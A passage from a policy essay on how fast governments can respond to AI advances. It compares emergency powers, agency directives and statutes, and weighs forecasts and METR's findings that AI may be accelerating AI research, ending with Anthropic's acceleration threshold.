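| Days to weeks | Emergency power | Legal authority, staff on call, criteria for use | SVB rescue, Fable 5 order |
| Weeks to months | Agency directive or rule | A mandate and current data | CISA's deadlines, the 2010 circuit breakers |
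| Years | Statute | Political agreement | AI Act, American state laws |

Automatic rules suit dangers that are easy to measure and actions that are easy to reverse. Prices are public, and a mistaken trading halt does little harm because the market can reopen, but mistakenly ordering every bank to switch off its AI could do a lot. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) expect that manual oversight may fail where a tool has very many users, and that automated oversight may become necessary despite its own risks. Breeden also thinks it is unrealistic to rely on a person to approve everything an AI agent does.

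Emergency powers are for cases when officials have days to judge an unfamiliar threat. Kolt and colleagues argue for using them early, contrary to the usual advice to wait for evidence. In a pandemic, closing borders works best before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. Later they know more, but closing the borders no longer achieves much. The case for strong intervention can therefore weaken as the evidence improves. This argument applies better to an AI model whose weights are about to become public than to a closed one.

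Agency directives are quicker than statutes and less drastic than emergency orders. In one such order from late October, CISA gave federal agencies a few days to address exploited flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). CISA set this deadline about six weeks before agencies had to apply the new directive's deadlines in full, while the extent of successful attacks was still unclear.

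Statutes will usually take too long to pass to respond to a particular advance in AI, but they can authorize faster measures, as the 2018 law behind the Fable 5 order did. A legislature that expects surprises should therefore spend less effort describing today's models and more specifying who may act, on what evidence, for how long and with what right of appeal.

Kolt and colleagues compared how four sets of AI rules can change, including the AI Act and President Biden's executive order. America's voluntary framework for managing AI risk is a self-described "living document" with regular reviews, and China calls its measures on generative AI interim. None of the four specifies what information should lead to a change.

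Kolt and colleagues don't see this as necessarily a defect, since detailed rules can't foresee every case. That is a reasonable argument for leaving a rule's content open, but less so for leaving its timing open. A law could let the regulator decide what to change while requiring it to review a threshold every three months, or whenever tests show that a relevant ability has doubled. That would shorten the recognition lag without committing anyone to a bad rule.

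### If AI automates AI research

All these limits assume a constant doubling time. If AI takes over more of the work of improving AI, each doubling could come sooner than the last.

Suppose the present doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time. An institution with a lag of three months is comfortably within the limit at first. After about 21 months the eighth doubling begins, which takes only 1.9 months, and the limit falls to 2.8 months. The institution is now too slow, although it works exactly as fast as before. (The 10% is invented for the example.)

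METR's autumn study of Anthropic suggests that some of this is already happening. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The estimated doubling of the pace is uncertain. The multiple ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR also cautions that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

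If the pace doubled and the doubling time fell from 4.2 months to 2.1, the longest workable delay would be about three months. At 1.4 times the old pace, it would be 4.3 months. METR took 11 weeks to examine Anthropic, which would use up most of a three-month limit before any institution made a decision. METR's ordinary test of a single model takes at least one to two weeks. Recognition can only become much faster if evaluators measure continuously from inside the companies.

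The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development substantially. It defines this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. It also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

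Lifland and colleagues get a date of July or September 2027 by extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line, and mid-2028 by extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to scenarios in which AI already makes progress 1.7 times as fast. The 1.7 figure comes from METR's study, so the earliest date depends heavily on evidence from one company.

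The 1.7 also surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. Either AI research is accelerating faster than their model predicted or the measurement is too high, and outsiders can't yet tell which. The forecasters had already revised their timelines once. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo reported that over about three months he had moved his median date for AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

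Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. He and Kokotajlo disagree about whether AI can keep finding better methods with a fixed supply of computing power, so that each improvement speeds up the next for a long time. In their discussion, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil put the chance of this happening over the next three years at 10 to 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

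Under the slower forecast, governments have until 2040, which is enough time for two laws that take as long as the AI Act, and agencies could learn from the first before legislators write the second. If AI automates its own research in 2027, almost any statute started now will come too late. The EU's duties for most high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027, and Illinois's compulsory audits don't begin until 2028. Governments would have to rely on powers they already hold, commitments companies have already made, and automatic rules they can write in the next few months.

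Even Erdil's lower estimate justifies planning for the fast case as well as the slow one. A 10 to 20% chance within three years is much higher than the chance of most disasters for which governments keep emergency plans. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that either of their probabilities is high enough to warrant a serious plan.

The forecasts disagree by more than a decade and can move by a year within months, so a trigger based on measured progress is safer than a fixed date. Anthropic's safety policy already has one, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. It applies when progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors before its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study,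 concludes from the published report that Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic wrote the threshold and decides when it applies, so a regulator that wanted to use it would need its own access to the company's measurements.
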